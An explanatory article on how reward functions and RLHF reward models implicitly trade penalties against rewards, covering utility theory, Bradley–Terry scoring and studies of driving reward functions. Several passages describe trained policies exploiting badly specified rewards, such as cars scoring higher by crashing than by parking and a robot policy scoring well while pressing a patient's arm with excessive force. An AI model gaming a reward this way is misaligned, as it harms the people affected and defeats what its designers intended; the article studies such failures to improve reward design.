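# How reward models trade penalties against rewards

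## Rewards, penalties and the exchange rate between them

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error which behaviour scores highest. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number. People usually call a positive number a reward and a negative one a penalty. The system's policy is how likely it is to give each answer or take each action, and training adjusts the policy to make the number as large as possible on average. Developers train chatbots and other language-model assistants this way to make them more helpful and less harmful. A single number then has to cover whether an answer helped, whether it was true and whether someone could use it to do damage.

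The reward hypothesis is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's proposal that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. Those conditions matter for penalties because they determine when it makes sense to trade a bad outcome against good ones at all.

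### From choices to a trained policy

For some tasks a programmer can write the reward function down. A maths answer matches the known solution or it doesn't, and code passes its tests or fails them. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, survey this kind of training, which goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good condolence letter, or for a careful reply to a question about medicines. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, gives this as the reason developers fall back on human choices as a proxy. The resulting procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), goes roughly like this:

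1. A language model that has already learned to predict text and to imitate good answers writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater, meaning a person who compares answers to produce training data, picks the better one. Raters do this for a large number of prompts.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes it, this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one.
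4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

The last step normally penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point. In the objective that Wang and colleagues give, the algorithm maximises average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this drift. β is therefore also an exchange rate, since it sets how much extra reward justifies each unit of drift.

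The rater only said which answer was better, but by step 4 every answer has a number, and the algorithm averages those numbers.

### The exchange rate

Suppose an assistant gets 1 point for a useful answer, loses 20 for a harmful one, and gets 0 for refusing. The exchange rate is the amount of one kind of outcome that offsets one unit of another under a given reward function. Here 20 useful answers offset one harmful answer, so a policy increases its total reward if it produces more than 20 additional useful answers for each additional harmful one.

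If a useful answer scores +1, a harmful answer −20 and a refusal 0, refusing 100 borderline requests gives a total of 0. If the assistant answers them all, and 96 answers are useful and 4 harmful, the total is 96 − 80 = 16, so training favours answering. With 95 useful and 5 harmful, the total is 95 − 100 = −5, so training favours refusing. The choice of +1 and −20 therefore determines whether four harmful answers in a hundred are tolerable, even if whoever chose them never considered that question.

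A bigger penalty changes the exchange rate but doesn't remove it. If a useful answer earns +1, a thousand useful answers offset a harmful one penalized at −1,000, and a million offset one penalized at −1,000,000. As long as the penalty is finite and the reward is positive, enough useful answers will outweigh a harmful one. The same applies to a reward model that nobody tuned by hand. It gives a score to the useful answer, the refusal and the harmful answer, and the gaps between those scores form a ratio that nobody at the company may have chosen or know.

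A hand-written reward function gives zero weight to any outcome it leaves out. If it scores usefulness and harm but has no term for flattery, two answers that differ only in flattery get the same score, and a policy that maximises reward will add any amount of flattery for the smallest gain in usefulness. Omissions are messier in learned reward models. If raters don't notice invented citations, their choices contain no penalty for them, and the reward model may even give them higher scores if they tend to appear in answers that raters like for other reasons. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that modelling preferences at best squeezes many dimensions into one scalar, and passes on a warning from researchers in human-computer interaction that any numerical model of preference may miss some of the preferences that matter.

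### Order and distance

A rater's choice gives ordinal information, which is which of two things is better. An exchange rate needs cardinal information, which is how much better, and the ordinal information doesn't determine it. Everyone in the example might agree that useful beats refusal and refusal beats harmful. The scores 1, 0 and −20 represent that ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −1. An answer with a 10% chance of being harmful and a 90% chance of being useful averages 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 under the first set of scores, which is worse than refusing, and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under the second, which is better than refusing.

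The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a more abstract version. A coin flip between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while a flip between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first flip ranks higher. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but the second flip now averages 5 and ranks higher. Averages of ordinal numbers are therefore meaningless, which matters here because reinforcement learning algorithms average rewards.

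One way to measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another is to offer them gambles. Frank Ramsey suggested this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in the 1940s. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until they don't care which they get. If they stop caring when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. That puts Bangkok at 0.75 if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or at 4 if it runs from 1 to 5.

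### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday calculation assumes that people value a lottery at the average value of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from four conditions on preferences. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome.

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
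- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options, with the same probability, doesn't change which option is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. These numbers are called utilities. If u represents the person's preferences in this way, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any constant b, and no other function does.

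A policy that actually maximises average reward behaves like a person whose preferences meet all four conditions, whether or not the people it serves have such preferences. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make this point about Completeness in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Some philosophers think that values such as happiness and justice are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. A scalar reward function can't represent this, because it gives each a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

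The Allais paradox is a famous counterexample to independence. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities produces both choices, and people who make them often don't feel they have made a mistake.

Continuity is the condition that matters most for penalties, because it implies that some modest gain can justify risking any outcome, however bad, if the chance of that outcome is small enough. Most people say they would not accept a chance of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

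In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) ask what the refusal would require. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 result that if Continuity is dropped and the other three conditions are kept, utilities become lists of numbers, compared the way a dictionary orders words, by the first entry and then, only in a tie, by the next. They then suppose an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. No quantity of good outcomes offsets it, so it has no finite exchange rate, and representing it takes two numbers instead of one. In their illustration, an agent gives up a large reward to take the safer of two routes, and goes for the larger reward only where both routes are equally safe.

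An absolute prohibition is a coherent goal, but a scalar reward function can't represent one. It is less clear that developers should want many such prohibitions. Almost any answer from a language model has some minute chance of contributing to harm, so if answers were compared on harm first and on usefulness only to break ties, exact ties would be rare and usefulness would hardly ever affect the choice. For most kinds of harm, a finite exchange rate is probably closer to what people would endorse on reflection, even if stating one is uncomfortable.

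### What the minus sign means

Utilities have no fixed zero point, so a penalty doesn't have to be negative. The table shows the assistant's original scores, the scores after adding 20 to each, and the scores after multiplying each by 5. The last column shows only their order.

| | Original | Plus 20 | Times 5 | Same order only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful answer | 1 | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
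| Harmful answer | −20 | 0 | −100 | −1 |
| Useful answers that offset one harmful answer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The second column has no negative numbers, but it ranks every mixture of the three outcomes exactly as the first does. The exchange rate in the bottom row is the drop in score from a refusal to a harmful answer, divided by the rise from a refusal to a useful one. Adding a constant to every score leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every score by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. Ratios of the raw scores do change when a constant is added, so the 5% by which a useful answer outscores a refusal in the second column has no meaning.

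The calculation needs a fallback to measure from, which here is refusal. Replacing a useful answer with a harmful one lowers the score by 21, because the useful answer is lost as well. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Decision Theory*, ratios of distances from zero are meaningful only if there is an argument for assigning zero to a particular option. Refusal is itself a bad outcome when a user asks how to stop heavy bleeding, which weakens the argument for assigning it zero, even though it looks like a natural candidate for an assistant.

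In practice, rescaling rewards can change the best policy in two cases. The first is when the brake in step 4 applies. Doubling every reward while leaving β alone has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the exchange rate between useful and harmful answers stays the same, but the policy drifts further in response to the rewards. The second is when rewards add up over many steps and the system can influence the number of steps. Adding 20 to the reward for every step then gives the system a reason to prolong the task. Bowling and colleagues prove that, for rewards of this kind, preferences determine the reward only up to a positive scale factor. Adding a constant is no longer allowed because zero is fixed as the value of an empty history, in which nothing happens.

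Adding up rewards over time is also an assumption. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a plain sum of rewards can represent preferences only if they satisfy an additivity condition as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. When an assistant's scores are added up, this condition means the twentieth useful answer counts as much as the first, and a second harmful answer to the same user is no worse than the first. A designer who thinks repetition makes the harm worse can't express that by scoring each answer separately.

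### Where a learned reward model gets its distances

Raters in RLHF don't usually choose between gambles. They choose between two answers, and the standard way to turn their choices into distances is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters are noisy and that the noise matters less when the answers are further apart:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the log-odds of choosing A equal r(A) − r(B). If raters choose A 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the reward difference is about 1. An even split corresponds to a difference of 0, and an 88% choice rate to a difference of about 2.

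Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choices. A score of −3 is therefore not a penalty in itself, because the answer that received it may be the best one available.

Both constructions produce distances, but from different facts about people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's distances come from the risks a person will accept. Bradley–Terry distances come from how reliably raters pick one answer over another, which may be a poor guide to how much they care. Lambert describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for reducing preferences to a reward function, but lists reasons to doubt that its assumptions hold for human raters. In step 4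 the algorithm averages Bradley–Terry scores as though they were von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and neither the theorem nor the formula gives a reason for the two sets of distances to agree.

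## Finding the exchange rate a reward function implies

Gambles can measure a person's utilities, and the same calculation works in reverse. If a reward function already supplies the numbers, anyone can solve for the gamble that breaks even under it and then ask whether people would take that gamble. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use this to check reward functions that programmers wrote by hand. The steps are:

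1. Choose a safe outcome that the system can get for certain, usually by doing nothing.
2. Choose two outcomes of a risky departure from it, one where the risk pays off and one where it doesn't.
3. Add up the reward over the whole of each outcome to get G(safe), G(success) and G(failure).
4. Solve G(safe) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(failure) for p. This is the indifference point, the probability of success at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the safe outcome.
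5. Compare p with the lowest chance of success that people would accept.

If people would insist on a higher chance of success than p, the reward function tolerates too much risk.

Suppose a completed drive scores +3, a drive that ends in a crash scores −1, and staying parked scores 0. If p is the probability of completing a drive, driving and parking have the same expected score when 3p − (1 − p) = 0, or p = 0.25. The reward function therefore favours driving whenever more than one drive in four succeeds. Knox and colleagues convert this threshold into distance per crash, which is easier to compare with real drivers. If the route is 1 km long and crashes happen halfway, a car at the threshold travels 1 km on each completed drive and 0.5 km on each of the three that crash. That is 2.5 km for three crashes, so the function favours driving if the car averages more than about 0.83 km per crash.

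The odds p/(1 − p) express the same exchange rate, and here they are 1 to 3. For the assistant with scores of +1, 0 and −20, the odds are 20 to 1, so p is about 95.2%.

### Published reward functions for driving

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training autonomous cars by reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them closely, writing to their authors for missing details. They could score only nine of the 10, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the other one.

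Seven of the nine functions gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked. For these seven, no probability solves the equation, because even a car certain to crash outscores a parked one. The table shows two of the seven, followed by the two functions that passed this first test.

| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed drive | Km per crash at indifference |
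| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City driving in a simulator (2017) | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none |
| Behaviour and motion planning (2020) | −3,711 | 175 | 550 | none |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 | 1.02 |

(For the crowd-driving crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but that doesn't produce their own value of p. The published reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

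The weights alone don't show how many crashes a reward function tolerates. In the intersection function, the penalty of 10 for a collision looks large next to the reward of 1 for getting across, but each crossing is only about 20 metres long, so the function breaks even at one crash every 110 metres.

For a human comparison, Knox and colleagues took police-reported crash rates for American drivers aged 16–17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied them by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of that age. The law allows 16-year-olds to drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk, so the two rates give very rough bounds on the risk that society accepts. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the drunk teenager's. The strictest accepted a crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one every 2,000 km.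 To make the worked example above require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, a designer would have to change the crash score from −1 to about −6,000.

These estimates rest on assumptions, though a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route where they couldn't find the real length, and one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. They also added up rewards at face value, although training in nearly all the papers discounted future rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its face value, so the training algorithms used different exchange rates from the ones estimated here.

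All nine functions score a completed drive above a crash, so a car that can drive well still scores higher by not crashing, and the result doesn't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. In the 2017 simulator function, though, almost all of the difference comes from the lost second half of the trip. Knox and colleagues calculate a loss of 500 points for the distance not driven and about 2 for the crash itself, mostly for leaving the lane.

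### How the rates arise

Penalties that accrue at every time step are one cause. The 2020 planner's reward function subtracts 50 points for a collision. It also subtracts points for driving below the target speed and adds points for keeping a distance from obstacles. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, a stationary car loses about 10 points a second on balance, so it loses as much by waiting five seconds as by colliding. Over the six-minute time limit, the parked car loses 3,711 points, including 50 for running out of time. The car that crashes halfway finishes with a positive score because it first collects 225 points for keeping its distance. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) write in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that when an obstacle blocks the way, a car may score better by driving into it than by waiting behind it.

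Accumulated penalties also make the exchange rate depend on settings that seem unrelated to safety. In the crowd-driving function, a parked car loses 1 point a second, and the estimate of 1.02 km per crash is based on a car staying parked for 120 seconds. Halving that time to 60 seconds would raise the estimate to about 3.2 km per crash with the same crash penalty.

Some exchange rates result from what the designers left out. A function that rewards progress but has no term for passengers' comfort doesn't penalize violent braking, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose reward functions lack a comfort term. They also point out that the simplest crash penalty is one fixed number, so a scrape at low speed gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Such a function has a single exchange rate for harms that almost everyone would weigh differently.

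Designers can also count the same outcome twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward function with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. If the collision penalty already includes damage to the car, the function penalizes each dent more than the designer intended. Both terms are still needed, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs, then counting repairs only once.

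Reward shaping is another source of distortion. It adds rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good results, so that the system learns faster. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers did this. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. A correctly weighted penalty for something undesirable in itself, such as using fuel, can improve the overall result by balancing it against other harms. Changing lanes is not undesirable in itself, so a car that gives up safety to avoid it gains nothing anyone wanted.

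### Tuning by trial and error

Most of these weights came from trial and error rather than from a judgement about how bad a crash is. Knox and colleagues heard from researchers behind eight papers, who all described some version of the same process for designing a reward function. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched what it did, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

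Booth, Knox and colleagues studied what this process produces in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

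Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted numbers that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, +0.3 for being only hungry, and +1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but the agent collects +0.3 for every step it is hungry but not thirsty, so its best policy is to stay beside the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) talked about how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up. Overlooking how rewards add up is also the mistake behind the waiting penalties in the driving papers, and here people made it with only four numbers to set.

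Tuning can also fit a reward function to the learning algorithm instead of the task. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had passed over a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did at the real task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07). A weight tuned until the agent behaved well may therefore reflect the algorithm more than how bad the outcome is. The evidence comes from a single grid world, and all but one of the participants were students, so the proportions may not hold for professional teams.

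*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison with people's preferences into a score that designers can use while they work. In its example, a successful drive earns a reward of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% averages 4, so it ranks above the parked car, although a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The function's ranking matches the person's on five of the six possible comparisons between these options and differs on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. When 11 practitioners chose between two reward functions at a time, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without this score and 93% with it.

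The score detects a bad exchange rate only if the comparisons include gambles near the rate people care about. In the driving example, any crash penalty above 90 gives a perfect score, whether it is 91 or 91,000. A designer who wants the function to rule out one crash in 10,000 drives has to ask people about gambles with odds like that, and those questions are hard to answer.

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the alignment score, and landers trained with their functions reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Participants with the score still changed the weights 44 times on average,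 compared with 50 times without it.

Language models can now do this tuning by writing reward functions as code, looking at how the trained policies performed and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems and reports that most of the functions are still weighted sums and that later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Automation makes the search easier, but the resulting function can still have a terrible exchange rate. One policy for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

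Weights that work in the situations a designer tried may fail in others. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) search for test environments that expose such failures. One was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed. Their tests used simulated designers, so they don't show how much the method would help real ones. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the system treat a hand-written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind, and act cautiously elsewhere. On this view, a crash penalty tuned on quiet streets is weak evidence of how large the penalty should be on a motorway.

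### The car that never moves

Low crash penalties have a practical purpose. A car drives badly at the start of training. If the penalty is as large as it should be, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current driving is too dangerous, keep the car parked, and never get the experience it needs to improve.

If the crash score in the worked example is changed to −6,000, a beginner that crashes on one drive in ten averages 2.7 − 600 = −597.3 per drive, far below the 0 it gets for staying parked. With a crash score of −10, it averages 2.7 − 1 = 1.7, so it keeps driving and can learn.

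Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject low penalties as the permanent solution. A good enough starting policy might avoid the problem. Otherwise, they say, the designer should first set the true penalty at a level that gives an acceptable risk on real roads. Any lower penalty should be used only temporarily in training, starting small and rising to the true value as the car improves. In the example, the finished car would choose to drive only if it crashed on fewer than about one drive in 2,000, and it should stay parked if it never becomes that good.

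This reply is plausible, but the paper only proposes it and leaves showing that it works to later research. It also depends on the developers finishing the schedule. If they stop early because the car seems to drive well, they deploy a policy that learned from a crash penalty they never meant to keep.

Booth and colleagues recommend a similar separation, with one reward function to define the task and another to help the algorithm learn. One known kind of shaping can safely add this help without a schedule. The designer assigns each situation a number, called its potential, which might rise as the car gets closer to its destination. Each step's reward then gains the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. Over an endless run, all the potentials cancel except the one at the start. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues prove that this leaves every preference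 between gambles unchanged when the gambles begin from the same distribution of starting situations. The added rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing the exchange rate the designer chose.

### Pricing outcomes in money

Finding the implied exchange rate does not establish what the penalty should be. Choosing the penalty is hard partly because metres of progress, seconds of delay and broken bones have no common unit. The weights have to convert between them, and designers often have no principled way to choose those weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the terms add up without weights. The reward for a drive would be the change in expected net profit, summed over everyone it affects, with prices for outcomes such as injuries perhaps based on what people would pay to avoid them. They knew of no autonomous-driving system trained this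 way.

Governments already put a price on the hardest item to value, a death. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, the value is $11.6 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2020. At that value, a drive worth $10 in total to everyone concerned would break even at one death in 1.16 million drives, leaving aside other costs. A dollar value is easier to debate than a weight of −0.00002 on collision damage.

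Even with a common unit, the designer still has to decide what to measure. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and it also harms other people. Progress is hard to measure too. A function that rewards each kilometre gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. To put a value on the difference, the designer would need to know how bad it is for the passenger to be stranded halfway, which depends on whether they were going to the pharmacy for urgent medicine or for a snack.

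## What choices between two answers reveal about strength of preference

A learned reward model has no hand-set weights, so its exchange rates have to come from the raters' choices. Whether the choices can determine those rates depends on how many different reward functions would have produced the same choices. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would rule out every alternative, and only partially identifiable if some alternatives would always remain.

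Developers don't need to rule out every alternative reward function. Adding 20 to every score in the assistant example left the best policy unchanged, so it does no harm that choices don't reveal the addition. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for when the remaining ambiguity is harmless. The data are good enough for choosing a policy if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same policy.

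### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Skalse and colleagues apply this test to comparisons between trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of actions and their results, such as a car's journey, and its value is the sum of its discounted rewards.

Suppose raters always pick the trajectory with the higher value, and can compare pieces of trajectories as well as whole ones. In some environments, their choices determine the reward function completely except for its scale, while in others they determine only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Choices alone can show how strongly a rater prefers one thing to another because rewards add up. If a rater prefers one delivered parcel to three clean windows, but four clean windows to one delivered parcel, then (ignoring discounting) a parcel is worth between three and four clean windows.

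Noisy choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula reveal more about the reward function than noiseless choices do. If raters compare pieces of trajectories, developers who know how noisy the raters are can determine the reward of every step that can happen, including its scale. If raters compare only whole trajectories, developers still can't detect potential-based shaping, but this shaping doesn't change any preference between gambles.

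Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories determine everything about the reward that noisy choices between whole trajectories do, except its scale.

Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about how strongly they prefer one answer than raters who never do. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mistakes become more frequent as the rewards of two answers get closer, so their frequency can be used to estimate the distance between the rewards. A rater who never makes a mistake always picks the answer with the higher reward, whether the difference is tiny or huge.

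The best policy in the same environment doesn't depend on the reward's scale or shaping, so noisy choices and choices between lotteries both provide enough information to find it. Noiseless choices can provide too little when outcomes depend on chance, because evaluating a gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. The scale does matter when training penalises drift from the starting model, as RLHF does, but developers can adjust the strength of that penalty to compensate.

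Ambiguity is more worrying when it concerns events that couldn't happen in the environment where raters made their comparisons, because none of these kinds of data determines the reward for such events. If raters have only compared chat answers, and the developers then give the assistant access to a user's files, no choice in the data is direct evidence of how bad deleting a file would be.

### Two developers with the same data

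Raters in RLHF normally choose between two answers to the same prompt. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm using only these choices can return the best available model for every set of preferences a developer might have, even if the raters are noiseless and the dataset is arbitrarily large.

The proof is by contradiction. Here it is with concrete prompts in place of the paper's abstract ones:

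1. Suppose an algorithm does always return the best available model. Give it two models to choose from, which behave identically except on two prompts. One prompt asks for a bug fix and the other for a birthday poem. Model 1 writes the better bug fix and Model 2 writes the better poem.
2. Consider two developers, a software company and a greetings-card company. They agree about which answer is better on every prompt, but the software company cares more about the bug fix and prefers Model 1 overall, while the card company prefers Model 2.
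3. Since the companies agree on every prompt, their raters make identical choices. The algorithm gets the same data from both and has to return the same model to both.
4. Whichever model it returns is the wrong one for one of the companies, which contradicts the assumption.

Gambles between answers to the same prompt don't help. In the paper, the two developers agree about all of these gambles as well. The card company could use them to measure all possible poems on one precise scale and all possible bug fixes on another without specifying how to convert between them.

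The theorem matters only when the available models require a trade-off. If a third model wrote both the better bug fix and the better poem, both companies would want it, and identical data could lead to it. Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that real training involves trade-offs. They trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly on raters' choices without a separate reward model, and tracked its loss on 100 prompts not used in training. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts the loss ended higher than it started. A higher loss on one comparison doesn't always mean a visibly worse answer, so 27% is only a rough guide to how often training sacrifices performance on one prompt for another.

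They also prove exactly how much freedom is harmless. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ rank all possible models in the same order if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x)

for some positive number a, which is the same for every prompt, and some constants b(x), which can differ from prompt to prompt. The constants are harmless because adding 7 to every poem's score adds the same amount to every model's total. (This assumes that the model can't influence which prompts it gets.) It follows that a poem scoring 5 needn't be better than a bug fix scoring 2.

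Scores on different prompts have to share the same scale factor. Suppose Model 1 scores 3 points higher than Model 2 on a bug fix and 1 point lower on a poem, so it is ahead by 2 overall. Multiplying only the poem scores by 10 would leave every choice between two poems the same but put Model 2 ahead by 7. For the exchange rates to be right, a 3-point gain must be worth the same on every prompt, and noiseless choices between answers to the same prompt can't establish that.

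### How bad the result can be

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that an algorithm that can't always find the best model isn't guaranteed to get close either. The paper treats a language model as a collection of strategies for answering, learned before any human feedback, and further training as learning when to use each one. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for many of them.

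The table adds numbers to one of their examples. The model can't tell the three prompts apart, so it must pick one strategy for all of them.

| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Strategy C is the best choice, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. Earlier research found that in such cases, standard RLHF makes the same choice as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so RLHF picks A. The ranks don't show that C loses narrowly on the first two prompts and beats A by a lot on the third.

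Zhao and colleagues then prove more generally that, for any starting model and any algorithm, there is some objective on which unlimited noiseless comparisons lead to a model that scores far below the best achievable one. The ratio of the best achievable score to that model's score grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The proof constructs a worst-case objective, so the ratio isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary training.

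They do point to one realistic candidate for strategy C: checking and correcting one's own reasoning, which wastes time on easy problems but prevents errors on hard ones. They took 50 maths and reasoning questions, found two correct answers to each, one that backtracked and one that didn't, and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro act as a rater. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That seems reasonable when both answers are correct, but a model trained on such choices may also stop checking itself on problems where it would have made a mistake.

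### Noise as a ruler

Both impossibility results assume noiseless raters. The Bradley–Terry model avoids them by using raters' inconsistency as a unit of measurement. If its formula holds, the software company and the card company no longer produce identical data, because the software company's raters are more consistent about bug fixes and the card company's are more consistent about poems. The formula also expresses differences between answers in the same unit for every prompt.

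*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) presents an algorithm that infers rewards from comparisons with a single reference trajectory. To find the reward of a new trajectory, the algorithm has people compare it with the reference many times, then calculates the reward difference from the fraction who prefer the new one. It requests these comparisons only when the remaining candidate reward functions differ on the new trajectory. The paper proves that this method finds a nearly optimal policy with a limited number of comparisons, provided the developers know the curve that links reward differences to choice rates.

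The weakness of the ruler is that people can be very consistent about things that hardly matter. Suppose two improvements to an assistant's answers get these choice rates:

- Raters choose the version with a small fix, such as the removal of a repeated sentence, 88% of the time. The reward difference is ln(88/12), or about 2.0.
- Raters choose the version without a piece of dangerous advice 98% of the time. The reward difference is ln(98/2), or about 3.9.

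Removing the dangerous advice therefore counts for only about twice as much as removing the repeated sentence. A policy that maximises this reward would give one more dangerous answer if doing so allowed two more small fixes elsewhere. Whitfill and Slocum describe a more extreme case, in which one improvement corrects an obvious spelling mistake and the other corrects dangerous medical advice. Raters would prefer the improved answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so both improvements would get about the same reward.

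A more sensible ratio would require choice rates that are impossible to observe. If the dangerous advice should count 20 times as much as the small fix, its reward difference should be 40. Under the formula, raters would then pick the dangerous answer once in about 240 million billion comparisons. But real raters misclick and misread, and if they do so even once in a hundred comparisons, no choice rate can exceed 99% and no reward difference can exceed ln 99, or about 4.6. The dangerous advice can then count at most 2.3 times as much as the small fix, however much the rater cares about it.

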